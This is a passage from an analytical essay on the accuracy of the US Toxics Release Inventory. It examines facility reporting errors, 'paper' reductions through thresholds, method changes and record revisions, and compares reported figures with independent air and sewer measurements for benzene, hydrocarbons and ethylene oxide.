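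When ProPublica asked whether EPA staff had ever queried the chromium figures, the agency said that they had, and that "the facility told them the data were accurate". EPA seems not to have taken the matter further. According to *TRI Data Quality*, an archived EPA page from about that time, the facilities staff would contact included those that had reported significantly different data to other EPA programmes, so comparing sources was already part of the process. Yet nobody at EPA seems to have compared the federal figure with the state's.

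The query failed because EPA sent it to the same people who had made the mistake and accepted their answer without seeing the calculation. An EPA official defended the system to ProPublica by pointing out that staff contact hundreds of facilities and that facilities must correct inaccurate data. I think Boeing would probably have corrected its figure, since it had no reason to want to be wrongly blamed for toxic pollution in Portland.

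### ProPublica's survey of 200 facilities

The Boeing case made ProPublica's reporters question the rest of their map, so they tried to contact the 200 facilities that appeared to create the greatest cancer risk to confirm the releases each had reported for 2014 to 2018. Of the 109 that replied, 71% said their figures were right and 29% admitted errors. Some had typed a number in the wrong place, some had used the wrong method, and others had confused the amount they bought with the amount they released.

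The survey doesn't show that 29% of TRI reports are wrong. The reporters chose facilities whose reported emissions implied a high risk, so plants that had overstated their emissions were more likely to be included than plants that had understated them. Ninety-one facilities didn't reply. The 71% that stood by their figures gave ProPublica the same kind of assurance that Boeing had given EPA.

The facilities also had more incentive to look for overestimates than underestimates. A manager who hears from a journalist that the plant may be giving its neighbours cancer has a strong reason to check whether the figure is too high, and no reason to volunteer that it is too low. ProPublica acknowledged this, and added that some companies might have lowered their estimates to avoid bad publicity. After publication, three more facilities told the newsroom that they were revising their figures downward.

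Correcting only the overestimates can make a total less accurate. Suppose two plants each release 1,000 pounds, but one reports 1,900 and the other reports 100. The reported total is 2,000 pounds, which is correct. If the first plant corrects its form after a call, the total falls to 1,100 pounds, just over half the true amount. EPA's summer queries are somewhat biased toward catching overestimates, because they concentrate on the largest reported releases and the highest risk scores. Staff also question large decreases and implausibly low air figures, which should reduce this bias.

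### Sewage works

Some errors come from EPA's own handling of the data. Factories send chemicals to public sewage works, which don't have to file TRI forms, so the factory reports what it sent and what became of it. Until 2013 EPA's software assumed by default that sewage works destroyed all the non-metallic chemicals they received. For 2013 the agency replaced this assumption with percentages based on experiments, so some of those chemicals now counted as released. But two queries in its public database kept using the old assumption.

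In early 2019, the Inspector General's auditors noticed that their totals from the database didn't match those from EPA staff. *Certain Toxic Release Inventory Data Disclosed to the Public Are Inaccurate* (Sheehan, 2019) warned the agency in April that communities and researchers would not always have accurate figures. Dunn, the head of EPA's chemical safety office, replied in *Response to Management Alert Report entitled Certain Toxic Release Inventory Data Disclosed* (2019) that staff had fixed both queries weeks before the alert and that the alert might overstate the problem. The missing releases came to between 24 and 31 million pounds a year, less than 1% of the total, and the forms for individual facilities had been correct throughout. Sheehan acknowledged in *OIG Reply to EPA's Response to Management Alert* (2019) that EPA had acted promptly.

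Dunn had a point about the size of the error. Still, it affected five years of data, and EPA found it only because someone outside the programme had added up the same numbers and got a different total.

The auditors also found inconsistencies in the same data. A factory that thinks it has better information can replace EPA's default percentages with its own without sending any evidence. Between 2014 and 2017, factories did this for about 35% of their transfers to sewage works, which cut the releases they reported by 3.4 million pounds, or about 19%. Many of the changes may have been improvements, but for 2017 the EPA Office of Inspector General counted more than 800 cases in which factories had sent the same chemical to the same sewage works and used different percentages. In one case, a factory reported that the works released 37% of the lead it received, while another factory reported 100%.

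Sewage works can sometimes settle such questions, because they monitor what industry sends them. NACWA, their national association, published a comparison of TRI figures with the works' monitoring data. It found several common errors. For example, some factories reported acids as released when they had used them to neutralise wastewater and should have reported zero.

EPA can compare two factories' forms for the same sewage works without measuring anything. After the 2020 audit, it agreed to look for conflicts between such forms every year and to require corrections where appropriate. It aimed to have the procedure in place by July 2021.

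## How can reported releases fall when pollution does not?

When a factory corrects its estimate of how much lead a sewage works releases, the reported total changes but the amount of lead in the river stays the same. Graham and Miller call it a paper change when the reported figure moves because the method, definitions or coverage changed. Most paper changes are legal, and some make the data more accurate, but they all make it harder to tell whether a plant has become cleaner.

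### New methods

The easiest way to report a lower release is to calculate it differently, for example by assuming that a filter catches more of the pollutant. The new assumption may well be better. Graham and Miller think that in the first few years some companies may have replaced cautious estimates with measurements. Their reported releases would then have dropped suddenly because the figures had become more accurate, even if the companies were releasing as much as before.

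New estimation methods can also push figures up. For 1994, the pulp and paper industry's trade association used new methods to estimate methanol air emissions, and the amounts that mills reported rose sharply, in some cases tenfold. If the new methods were right, a mill whose figure rose tenfold had previously reported only a tenth of what it emitted, which was important for its neighbours to know. But anyone who compared only the 1993 and 1994 figures would have concluded that the mill had become far dirtier in a single year.

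### Recycling that stops counting as waste

The recycling that facilities report as part of their total waste excludes "in-process recovery", which the Pollution Prevention Act treats as recycling integral to making the product. When Graham and Miller wrote, the TRI instructions didn't define the term, so each facility could decide which of its recycling qualified.

Suppose a plant distils 100,000 pounds of dirty solvent for reuse each year and releases another 5,000 pounds. If it counts the distillation as recycling, it reports 105,000 pounds of waste. The following year it decides that the still is part of the production line, and reports 5,000 pounds. Its reported waste has fallen by 95%, though its equipment is the same. Its reported *release*, however, is 5,000 pounds in both years.

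The difference between waste and releases matters for interpreting the best-known attempt to find out how common paper changes were. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?*, presented a telephone survey by the Hampshire Research Institute, a non-profit group in Washington. According to Currie and Schmieder, the survey covered plants whose reported releases had changed a lot.

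Later accounts of the result measure different things. Graham and Miller write that paper changes made up half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994. Currie and Schmieder write that changes in plant operations and production levels explained more than 90% of the reductions in releases, which leaves less than 10% for paper changes. Both figures can be correct if many facilities relabelled their recycling, since that shrinks reported waste without affecting releases. Catherine Miller co-wrote both the survey and the later article with Graham, so she presumably chose the word "waste" deliberately. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the survey as showing that half of the fall in releases happened only on paper.

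The 90% figure is only partly reassuring. The surveyors relied on what facilities told them over the telephone, and a manager would probably rather attribute a drop in reported releases to new equipment than to a new calculation method. The figure also counts lower production as a real change. That is correct, because a plant that makes half as much usually pollutes less, but the plant may be no cleaner per ton of product.

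### Dropping below the threshold

A plant that uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent to clean metal parts is over the 10,000-pound reporting threshold. Say it releases 4,000 pounds and reports this. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 3,900. It no longer has to file a form, so its reported release falls from 4,000 pounds to zero, although its actual release has fallen by only 2.5%.

If business picks up and the plant uses 10,100 pounds in the third year, its release reappears in the database. A plant can also drop out if it cuts its staff to fewer than ten full-time employees. EPA (2019) lists reductions in staff and production among the many reasons a facility may report one year and not the next.

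The federal form has no question about why a facility has stopped reporting, so national data can't show how often this happens. Massachusetts has better data because its Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires facilities to report both their use and their releases of each chemical. The state also includes an optional question for facilities that have stopped reporting a chemical. Bennear's *What do we really know?* (2008) uses these data to estimate how much pollution goes unreported below the threshold. An earlier version, published under the name Lori Snyder in EPA's workshop proceedings *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), gives the method in full.

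Between 1990 and 1999, 1,092 Massachusetts facilities filed 23,200 chemical reports. In 3,758 cases, a facility reported a chemical one year and not the next, and in about a third of these cases it answered an optional question about why. In two-thirds of the answers, the facility said it still used the chemical, but in amounts below the reporting threshold. In only about 12% did it say it had stopped using the chemical, that year or for good, without naming a substitute.

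Bennear then had to guess the reason for each facility that hadn't given one. She fitted a statistical model to the facilities that had, using how far each had been above the threshold, how much it had released, its industry and the year. The model classified 72% of the unexplained cases as drops below the threshold.

Nobody knows what these plants released after they stopped reporting, so Bennear tried three assumptions:

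| Assumed release after a plant drops below the threshold | Fall in total releases, 1991–1999 | Fall in on-site releases, 1990–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, as the published data imply | 53.9% | 75.7% |
| Declining each year at the average rate for reporting plants | 36.4% | 68.2% |
| Unchanged forever | 30.9% | 43.1% |

Under the harshest assumption, plants that stopped reporting account for 23 percentage points of the 54% fall in total reported releases. Bennear's main finding, that reporting thresholds may account for up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts, is based on this estimate.

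The 40% figure is a worst case and depends heavily on guesses about why silent facilities stopped reporting. The maximum fell to 24% when Bennear counted only the silent cases with at least a 75% estimated chance of being a drop below the threshold. It fell to 15% when she counted only facilities that had said they dropped below it. The worst case also relies on the strong assumption that a plant never cuts its releases again after dropping below the threshold. Bennear offers some evidence that this isn't absurd. In 287 cases, a plant later came back above the threshold, and on average it then released 796 pounds more than in its last report before the drop. But these plants' use of the chemical had grown again, so they probably aren't typical.

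The size of the reported fall also depends on the starting year. Reported off-site releases rose between 1990 and 1991, so if the comparison starts in 1990, total releases fall by only 36.7%, or by 0.6% under the harshest assumption. On-site releases fell by at least 43% under every assumption, so there was a real decline in Massachusetts, though its size is uncertain.

#### Which plants look clean?

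The missing releases affect comparisons between plants even more than they affect the trend. Bennear sorted facilities into four groups by their reported releases in each year, then sorted them again with the missing releases added at their last reported level. Both versions of the study say that up to 45% of facilities change groups. However, in the 2004 version's table for total releases, 2,950 of 6,590 cases (45%) stay in the same group, so the share that moved should apparently be 55%.

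The errors are concentrated among the plants that look cleanest. About 66% of cases in the lowest-release group moved to a higher one, while 24% of those in the highest-release group moved down. The shares are 33% and 7% if only the facilities that explained themselves are counted. This makes sense because a plant that has stopped reporting a chemical looks the same as one that releases none of it. A list of the worst polluters is therefore more trustworthy than a list of the cleanest plants.

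#### Were the plants avoiding the form?

Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, summarise the Massachusetts results as a "strategic response" to the thresholds. The evidence for strategy is fairly weak. Bennear found that plants just above the threshold were the most likely to drop below it, which is what one would expect whether managers were avoiding the paperwork or publicity or chemical use was just varying with orders. An ordinary bad year will take a plant down to 9,900 pounds much more easily from 10,400 than from 50,000.

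Tom Beierle, who commented on the paper at the EPA workshop, made a different objection, that managers who reported using less of a chemical were not "admitting to a crafty way of avoiding TRI-type reporting". Massachusetts passed its law to persuade companies to use fewer toxic chemicals, so these managers were doing what the state had asked. Using less also reduces the risk of accidents at the plant and on the road. Beierle also pointed out that all three of Bennear's scenarios start from the same total, although the true worst case would include plants that were already releasing chemicals unreported in the first year.

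Massachusetts isn't representative of the whole country. Its facilities reported average releases of about 23,000 pounds in the 1990s, compared with 166,000 elsewhere, so they were probably closer to the threshold and more likely to cross it. But the federal thresholds are generally higher than the state's, which would leave more pollution unreported. Bennear doesn't offer a national estimate.

The national figures for lead give some idea of what a reporting threshold can leave out. For 2001, EPA lowered the lead threshold to 100 pounds. The number of facilities reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, and reported releases rose from 374 million pounds to 443 million. Roughly three-quarters of the facilities that reported lead in 2001 hadn't reported it the year before. They accounted for 33.5 million pounds of the increase, which was less than a tenth of all lead releases reported for 2001.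 Many of them had presumably been releasing lead all along.

Bennear suggested adding the Massachusetts question to the federal form so that researchers could measure the problem nationally. John Dombrowski, then associate director of EPA's TRI division, liked the study and said that his staff had long wondered about facilities "popping in and out of reporting". But he said of adding the question, "to be honest, that's not going to happen". EPA was trying to reduce paperwork at the time and was considering raising the thresholds.

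### Switching to chemicals that aren't on the list

A plant can also stop reporting a chemical by replacing it with one that EPA doesn't list. Graham and Miller consider this one of the programme's main weaknesses, because the incentive to switch is the same whether the substitute is safer or more dangerous. If a plant replaces 20,000 pounds of a listed solvent with the same amount of an unlisted one, its reported release falls to zero, but it may emit as much vapour as before.

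When a plant replaces a listed chemical with an unlisted one, its reported releases fall because it really has stopped releasing the first chemical. Whether this is a real improvement depends on how toxic the substitute is, and the inventory contains nothing about the substitute. In Massachusetts, about 7% of the facilities that explained why they had stopped reporting a chemical said they had substituted another. Some of these substitutes may have been on the list, and so may have appeared on other forms. Currie and Schmieder conclude that it is impossible to know to what extent companies across the country switched to unlisted chemicals.

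Reported releases can change because EPA changes the list of reportable chemicals, even when a plant's actual releases stay the same. EPA added 286 chemicals and categories for 1995 alone. EPA's *Year-to-Year Comparison of Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2022) therefore compares only "core" chemicals, which were reportable in the same way throughout the period. Graham and Miller do the same, so they leave out ammonia, aluminium oxide, hydrochloric acid and sulphuric acid, whose definitions or listings had changed. This method works well for changes that EPA makes for every plant, but it can't remove changes that an individual plant makes, such as a new emission factor or a drop below the reporting threshold, because the chemical stays on the core list.

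### Revising old forms

A plant's figures for past years can also fall, because facilities can revise or withdraw old forms. At the 2004 workshop, Dombrowski advised researchers to account for this when explaining why releases were falling.

The effect on the trend depends on which years a company revises. Suppose a plant has reported 10,000 pounds every year for a decade and then finds a better estimation method that gives 4,000. If it revises all ten years, the reported trend stays flat at a lower level. If it revises only the last three, the database shows a 60% fall three years ago, even though the plant's actual releases did not change then.

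Ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment and make other chemicals, is the most controversial example. In 2016 EPA concluded that it was 30 times more carcinogenic than previously thought. In 2018 a national assessment by the agency showed elevated cancer risks in more than 100 census tracts, mostly because of ethylene oxide. The Intercept's *Trump EPA Invited Companies to Revise Pollution Records of a Potent Carcinogen* (2021) found that companies had since changed past reports to show lower emissions, in at least some cases apparently at EPA's invitation. The changes removed almost 270,000 pounds of emissions from the records, according to a later Intercept podcast episode, *Trump's EPA Helped Erase Records of Almost 270,000 Pounds of Carcinogenic Pollution*.

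The companies had a lot at stake in the figures they reported, because a lower reported release reduces the modelled cancer risk proportionally, even if actual pollution stays the same. EPA modelled the risk around a plant in Port Neches, Texas, using emissions of about 22,000 pounds a year, and estimated more than 400 extra cancers per million people at a nearby middle school. The plant had reported 60,836 pounds for 2016. The Intercept found that using this figure raises the estimated risk near the school to more than 1,000 per million.

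Keri Powell, an environmental attorney, said companies were reviewing and reducing their figures "because there's increased public concern", according to One Breath Partnership's *Trump's EPA encouraged companies to revise their records about a cancer-causing chemical* (2021). Regulators sometimes took part. According to Georgia Health News' *Trump officials thwarted EPA action on cancer-causing gas, report says* (2021), emails show that in the months after the national assessment came out, Georgia's environmental agency worked quietly with sterilising companies to refine the amounts they had reported.

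Powell is very likely right about why the companies rechecked their old figures, but that doesn't make the new figures wrong. When each pound on the form implies 30 times as much cancer as before, a cautious overestimate that used to be harmless starts to make the company look much more dangerous, and an honest company would want to replace it. But these companies, like the ones ProPublica contacted, had little reason to look for underestimates too. They also made the changes quietly, so people who relied on the public records to judge the risk had little chance to examine the new calculations.

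### Lawful choice, honest error or deception?

Different reasons for a missing form can look identical in the database. If a plant reports 8,000 pounds one year and files no form the next, it may have used slightly less of the chemical, fallen below the reporting threshold and lawfully stopped reporting. The employee who filled in the form may have left. Or the managers may know that the plant is still over the threshold and have decided not to report.

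Purchase records would usually show whether the plant should have filed. In Massachusetts some of this evidence is public, because facilities report their chemical use, although they supply those figures themselves. Distinguishing a mistake from a lie is much harder, because it requires evidence of what somebody knew, such as an internal email or a second set of calculations. Natan and Miller's telephone survey could not provide that evidence, since a manager who had deliberately falsified a form would be unlikely to admit it to a researcher, and neither could Bennear's statistical model.

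The direction of an error can help show whether it was honest. NACWA describes a factory that had permission to discharge acetone to a sewage works once a week but calculated its TRI figure as if it did so every day, and reported six times the amount that monitoring showed. Another factory counted the same copper twice, once as treated on-site and once as recycled elsewhere. These were almost certainly honest mistakes, because the factories had nothing to gain from looking dirtier than they were. Correcting them would lower the reported figures without reducing pollution, as with Boeing's chromium.

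Honest mistakes should also go in both directions if they are random, but greenhouse gas reports suggest that companies' mistakes often don't. These reports are separate from the TRI, and no federal law required the ones that researchers have studied. *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* (Harvey, 2025) describes a November 2025 study by three researchers from Harvard and the University of Michigan, who examined reports by 724 large American companies from 2010 to 2024. The companies later changed 58% of their estimates, usually upward. Harvard Kennedy School found that 74% of S&P 500 companies had revised figures in their 2010 to 2020 reports at least once, and that most revisions to totals were upward. Cohen and Rouen, two Harvard researchers, estimate that companies had left out more than 135 million tons of emissions.

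Upward revisions to past figures can create a false decline. Suppose a company emits 100,000 tons every year, first estimates each year's emissions at 90,000, and corrects the figure to 100,000 a year later. Each new report will compare 90,000 tons for the latest year with 100,000 for the year before, so the company can announce a 10% cut every year even though its emissions stay the same.

A company that wanted to look good would report a low figure first and raise it later, since journalists and investors pay most attention to the newest figure. A disorganised company would do the same, because it might overlook a warehouse or a fleet of vans and discover it later, but is unlikely to count one that doesn't exist. The lopsided pattern is good evidence that first estimates tend to be too low, but it can't show that anyone meant them to be. For an individual plant, even the direction of the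 error is unknown until somebody obtains the calculations or measures the pollution.

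## What do independent measurements show?

Facilities report their releases to the TRI in pounds per year, but an instrument outside a plant measures the concentration of a chemical in the air at that spot. To compare the two, researchers have to model how the wind dilutes the chemical and subtract whatever came from other sources. Most studies that have tried this suggest that refineries and chemical plants release more than they report, in some cases many times more, though the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction.

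### From a reading to a release

The simplest calculation assumes a single source and a steady wind:

release per second = (reading − background) × volume of air the plume mixes into per second

The background is the concentration that would be there without the plant. For an instrument directly downwind of a source near the ground, the volume is π × wind speed × the plume's sideways spread × its vertical spread. Both spreads grow with distance from the source, and modellers calculate them with standard formulas.

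Suppose an instrument reads 2 micrograms per cubic metre, the background is 0.25, and the plume mixes into 5,000 cubic metres of air per second. The plant is then releasing (2 − 0.25) × 5,000 = 8,750 micrograms per second, or about 610 pounds a year if it never stops. If the plume mixes into twice as much air, the estimate rises to about 1,220 pounds. If the air volume is right but the background is 1 microgram per cubic metre, the estimate falls to about 350 pounds.

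In *Ethylene Oxide Exposure Attribution and Emissions Quantification Based on Ambient Air Measurements*, Olaguer, Robinson and colleagues (2019) used this method to estimate ethylene oxide leaks from a plant in Grand Rapids, Michigan, that sterilised medical equipment with the gas. They worked for the state's environmental regulator, which had collected air in canisters at 16 sites around the city for 24 hours in March 2019. They fitted the formula to the 12 downwind sites to estimate the background level and the plant's leaks together, and put the leaks at 594 pounds a year. The company's own estimate for 2018, based on measurements of the air inside the building, was 420 pounds. They considered a 41% difference normal for emissions data and concluded that the company's figure was consistent with theirs.

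The estimate's stated uncertainty of 28 pounds covers only how well the 12 readings fitted the formula. It's also possible that the wind model was wrong or that one day in March was unlike the rest of the year. The estimate depends heavily on the canister across the street from the plant, which held 2.08 micrograms per cubic metre when no other site exceeded 0.37. With this much uncertainty, a 41% gap means very little, though a tenfold gap would be much harder to attribute to the method.

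Researchers can also work forwards from the reported release, using a model to predict the concentration at a monitor and comparing the prediction with the reading. A reading ten times the prediction means a release ten times the reported one only if the unreported pollution escapes from the same places as the reported pollution. A ground-level leak beside the monitor raises the reading far more per pound than gas from a tall stack.

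### Houston's missing hydrocarbons

In the early 2000s, Texas's environmental regulator was investigating which hydrocarbons caused Houston's ozone to form so quickly. It compared the amounts in the city's air with the amounts companies reported emitting, and found that the reports were far too low. It calculated correction multipliers of 5.6 for the most reactive hydrocarbons, such as ethylene, and 4.8 for several dozen others. For some of these chemicals, it then replaced the companies' figures with its own corrected inventory. This is fairly strong evidence, since a state regulator has no obvious reason to make its own industry look dirtier.

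Two campaign groups took the multipliers and applied them to the whole country. Environmental Integrity Project and Galveston-Houston Association for Smog Prevention's *Who's Counting?* (2004) starts with the air releases of ten hydrocarbons in the 2001 TRI. It multiplies the figures from 817 refineries and chemical plants by 4.8 or 5.6 and leaves every other facility's figures alone. The ten chemicals include these six:

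| Chemical | Reported (million lb) | Adjusted (million lb) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene | 23.9 | 123.6 | 5.2 |
| Propylene | 13.9 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| 1,3-Butadiene | 2.1 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Benzene | 5.9 | 20.5 | 3.5 |
| Toluene | 71.5 | 117.5 | 1.6 |
| Styrene | 46.5 | 57.9 | 1.2 |
| **All ten** | **272.1** | **605.9** | **2.2** |

According to the study's summary, releases of carcinogens such as benzene and butadiene are "four to five times higher" than the TRI reflects. The ratio is actually 3.5 for benzene and 5.3 for butadiene, and the quoted range is much too high for the ten chemicals together. It is closer to the Texas multipliers used as inputs to the calculation.

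The differences between the ratios also don't show which chemicals companies estimated most accurately. Styrene's ratio is low because most reported styrene came from industries that the groups didn't adjust. Benzene had no multiplier of its own and shared the 4.8 with dozens of other chemicals.

The groups argue that Houston's multipliers can be used for plants in Ohio for now, because plants everywhere rely on the same federal emission factors and no other state had measured the size of the error. They also cite signs of under-reporting elsewhere, including a 1993 Dutch study that used aircraft to measure hydrocarbons around the industrial area of Rijnmond. This supports the claim that the problem isn't confined to Texas, but it doesn't support a multiplier of 4.8.

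The multipliers don't even fit all of Houston. When Texas officials looked at four hydrocarbons in different parts of the region, plants in some areas seemed to be releasing 13 to 14 times what they reported, while in a few others the error was only 20–90%. About a quarter of the 334 million pounds that the groups added to the national total belongs to Houston's main petrochemical counties (Harris, Brazoria, Galveston and Chambers), where the multipliers at least describe the local average, and the rest is extrapolation. If the right multiplier for all 817 plants were 2, the missing amount would still be 80 million pounds.

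The method is weakest for individual plants. The groups acknowledge that their results can't provide accurate estimates for specific facilities, and that some plants may monitor more and err less. But they still publish a new ranking of named plants, in which Eastman Chemical's site in Longview, Texas, rises from 63rd to 3rd. They would have multiplied a plant's figure like any other even if it had paid for good measurements.

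### Three refineries

Refineries offer a more direct test, because EPA has required them to monitor benzene at their boundaries since 2018. Oil & Gas Watch, a news service run by the Environmental Integrity Project, describes a comparison by Andrew Gray and Ranajit Sahu, air-pollution modellers who worked with the group. They used EPA's standard dispersion model to predict fence-line benzene concentrations from the emissions that three refineries had reported for 2019. They then compared the predictions with the monitor readings, after subtracting benzene from other sources.

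Benzene readings were 7 times the predicted level at Houston Refining, 27 times at the Navajo refinery in New Mexico and 28 times at the Pasadena refinery near Houston. The New Mexico result may be the easiest to attribute to the refinery, since Navajo is the only large industrial source of benzene in its town, whereas the Houston refineries have many others nearby.

At least part of the gap came from short episodes. Gray estimated that for two weeks in October 2019, the Pasadena refinery emitted benzene at more than 200 times its reported average rate. At that rate, two full weeks of emissions would be nearly eight times its reported annual total. At Navajo, a leaking tank released over eight tons between late March and the end of May, more than three times what the refinery reported for the year.

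The tank also shows why a ratio of concentrations isn't a ratio of emissions. Adding the leak to the reported total would make Navajo's emissions a little over four times the reported figure, far below the 27-fold ratio of concentrations. Either the refinery had many other unreported sources, or the tank was close enough to the monitors to raise the readings out of proportion to the size of the leak. So Oil & Gas Watch is wrong to say that these refineries emitted up to 28 times what they reported. It seems likely, though, that at least one of them understated its emissions several-fold.

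The emissions figures came from the data behind EPA's National Emissions Inventory, not from TRI forms. Three refineries are also too few to represent the industry, especially if the group chose them because their readings were high. Oil & Gas Watch doesn't report the companies' side.

The Environmental Integrity Project, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, was involved in the Houston extrapolation, this comparison and the Port Neches measurements below. Its advocacy is a good reason to look closely at which plants it picked and how it worded its conclusions, but a weaker reason to doubt the refinery data, because the refineries supplied both the emissions figures and the fence-line readings, and the modellers used EPA software.

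### Ethylene oxide in Louisiana

Ethylene oxide is much harder to measure than benzene because it can harm health at concentrations far too low for most instruments to detect. EPA's limit for acceptable lifetime cancer risk, 1 in 10,000, corresponds to about 11 parts per trillion (ppt).

In February 2023 a team led by Johns Hopkins University measured ethylene oxide in the air around the petrochemical plants between Baton Rouge and New Orleans, using two vans fitted with laser instruments. They covered the route in 23 drives over 27 days and reported averages only for stretches of road that they had passed in at least 15 separate hours. *Ethylene Oxide in Southeastern Louisiana's Petrochemical Corridor* (Robinson, Tehrani and colleagues, 2024) compares the results with EPA's modelled concentrations for 13 census tracts. EPA's model relies on emissions that companies reported for 2019. The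 measurements were higher in all 13 tracts. The median tract had 22.7 parts per trillion, against 2.5 in EPA's model.

Peter DeCarlo, one of the researchers, said that concentrations based on industry's reports were two to ten times lower than the measured concentrations, according to ABC News' *Researchers find higher levels of dangerous chemical than expected in southeast Louisiana*. The team did not calculate how many pounds any plant released.

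Background levels complicate the comparison between the measurements and EPA's model. Similar instruments have found about 18 ppt in a suburb of Boston and less than 20 ppt in a suburb of Atlanta. If the Louisiana background is about the same and EPA's model excludes it, the plants added only 3 to 5 ppt in the median tract, not much more than the 2.5 ppt EPA estimated. The exact source of the background seems to be unknown, but it would be unfair to attribute all of it to inaccurate reporting by the local plants.

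Background ethylene oxide can't explain the gap in the worst places. In one tract, the measured average was 54.3 ppt higher than EPA's estimate. Around a single industrial block with three ethylene oxide plants, the vans passed through 50 plumes that peaked above 1,000 ppt. These occurred on 18 different days, so a single accident can't account for them. Wind direction indicated that the sources were inside the block. Robinson and colleagues note that reported emissions fell by 31.5% between 2019 and 2022, so EPA's model would presumably have predicted even lower concentrations for 2023. They measured for only a month and only from roads, but they doubt that either limitation explains most of the gap.

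The same paper casts doubt on older measurements from steel canisters, because ethylene oxide can form inside a canister before it is analysed. Canisters at 15 EPA sites, none within 10 kilometres of a reporting plant, averaged 167 ppt, more than seven times the level the team measured at its parked van. Some of the paper's authors work for the companies that make the laser instruments, but others have found the same problem. The Michigan estimate is probably less vulnerable to this error than it looks. If every canister there gained the same amount, the method would have counted the extra as background, and the estimate of the plant's leaks would not have changed.

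Industry's main reply is to dispute how toxic the gas is. The American Chemistry Council has called EPA's method of judging its toxicity deeply flawed. Sheehan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), most of them at the consulting firm Exponent, point out in *Ethylene Oxide Exposure in U.S. Populations Residing Near Sterilization and Other Industrial Facilities* that the human body produces ethylene oxide. They estimate that the typical amount is equivalent to breathing 1,100 to 5,500 ppt, at least a hundred times EPA's limit, and argue that a limit this low is useless for spotting excess exposure. They might be right, but a plant that emits twice what it reports has still filed an inaccurate form, regardless of how toxic the gas is.

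### Port Neches

In August 2026 many of the same researchers went to Port Neches, the Texas town where the modelled cancer risk depended heavily on which emissions figure EPA used. The Indorama plant there reports emitting more ethylene oxide to the air than any other plant in the country, with 8.1 tons for 2023 and 6.9 tons for 2024. The Environmental Integrity Project took canister samples at three residential sites for five days. Average concentrations at the three sites were 172, 75 and 50 ppt, or roughly 4 to 16 times the 11 ppt limit.

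Johns Hopkins and the instrument maker Aerodyne ran three continuous analysers alongside the canisters at the location with the highest average, and got similar results. This largely resolves the objection to canisters for the 172 ppt figure, but not for the other two figures. Bloomberg Philanthropies and Beyond Petrochemicals, a campaign against the industry's expansion, paid for the two teams to take part.

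The concentrations varied a lot. Raw Story's *Fury as Trump-exempted plant spews cancer-causing fumes near middle school* (2026) relays a New York Times report that one 24-hour sample averaged 420 ppt and that the gas briefly spiked to about 12,000 ppt one evening. The 420 ppt day seems to account for almost half of the five-day total at the worst location. Indorama told the Times that its early review had found no "upset conditions or disruptions" at its ethylene oxide plants that day. If that is right and the gas came from Indorama, normal operation can produce such readings, and the company's annual estimate should include the emissions behind them. EPA replied that older pollution rules still apply to the plant.

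These readings measure what people nearby were breathing, but don't by themselves show that Indorama filed a false report. In 2024 EPA had already estimated that the plant's emissions created a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 500 for the people most exposed, which is 20 times the limit and corresponds to about 220 ppt. None of the three averages was that high, though the comparison is rough because EPA's estimate covers a lifetime at the worst spot and the samples cover five days at three others. A plant can report accurately and still expose its neighbours to an unacceptable risk, as the steriliser in Grand Rapids seems to have done. It eventually agreed to stop sterilising and pay a penalty.

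To show that Indorama's figure was wrong, somebody would have to use the readings and wind records to estimate the pounds emitted over a period much longer than five days.

### Reports that are too high

The best evidence of over-reporting comes from sewer discharges. *Improving Toxic Release Inventory Reporting Accuracy* (Association of Metropolitan Sewerage Agencies, now NACWA, 1997) compared TRI figures with monitoring data for selected factories that discharged to six sewage agencies, from Seattle to Jacksonville. It concluded that companies tended to overstate what they sent to the sewers.

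Acids caused many of the errors. Some factories bought nitric acid at 67% strength but reported the weight as if it were pure, which overstated the amount by about half. Another factory counted the same phosphoric acid both as sent to the sewage works and as released to the environment, which overstated its release by 10,000%. The study also found a few small understatements, such as factories leaving out slight losses of acid to the air.

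But most of these errors came from misreading the instructions, and the study provides much less evidence on whether companies estimated quantities correctly. Only four of the factories had monitoring data for any chemical they reported, which allowed checks on seven chemicals. For five of them (chromium, copper, chloroform and two plasticisers), the reported figures roughly matched the monitoring data. The reported figure for chloroprene was six times too high, judging by a single sample.

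The seventh was acetone, on which the study is inconsistent. According to the main text, the factory mentioned earlier overstated its weekly discharges sixfold. But according to the appendix, the factory reported about 34,000 pounds, and the monitoring data gave six times as much if one assumed daily discharges. Assuming weekly discharges instead gives roughly 30,000 pounds, so the factory's figure may have been about right.

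The monitoring data also came from the factories themselves, so this wasn't strictly verification. The association had an interest in the result, since it wanted EPA to stop counting most discharges to sewage works as releases. Still, the study is a reason not to apply a multiplier like Houston's to the whole inventory.

Some evidence from city air also supports the reports, at least on the direction of change. A study by the consulting firm ERG, cited by the EPA Office of Inspector General, found that concentrations of nine toxic pollutants in ten metropolitan areas generally fell between 1992 and 2003. Estimated emissions fell substantially over nearly the same period, so that decline was probably at least partly real. But city monitors also pick up pollution from cars and small businesses, and large industrial sites accounted for only about 11% of the average American's cancer risk from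 toxic air pollution. City air could therefore have improved even if factories had cut very little. Comparing trends for particular chemicals near particular plants, as de Marchi and Hamilton did, is a stricter test.

### Leaks, tanks and flares

The largest errors seem to involve light hydrocarbons, such as ethylene, butadiene and benzene, that escape from refineries and petrochemical plants by some route other than an ordinary stack. The Environmental Integrity Project and the Galveston-Houston Association for Smog Prevention cite several investigations that attributed the errors to flares (which burn off unwanted gas), cooling towers and leaking equipment. In 1999 the minority staff of a House committee estimated that refineries did not report more than 80 million pounds a year of volatile chemicals from leaking valves, including over 15 million pounds of toxic ones. A study of refineries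 around Philadelphia listed flares, cooling towers and non-routine operations as suspected sources.

Stack monitors miss these sources, so plants estimate the emissions with factors that usually assume equipment in normal condition. Those factors poorly reflect a tank that leaks for two months. The Houston and refinery studies both suggest that plants understate their emissions, and the error for an individual plant can easily be several-fold.

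Ethylene oxide may have the same problem. Companies in the Louisiana corridor attributed 27% of their 2022 emissions of the gas to leaks, and the concentrations measured near some plants are hard to reconcile with the emissions those plants reported. But no one has yet converted those readings into pounds emitted. Researchers have done that for only one plant, in Grand Rapids, which had measured its own indoor air to estimate its emissions and reported a figure reasonably close to theirs.

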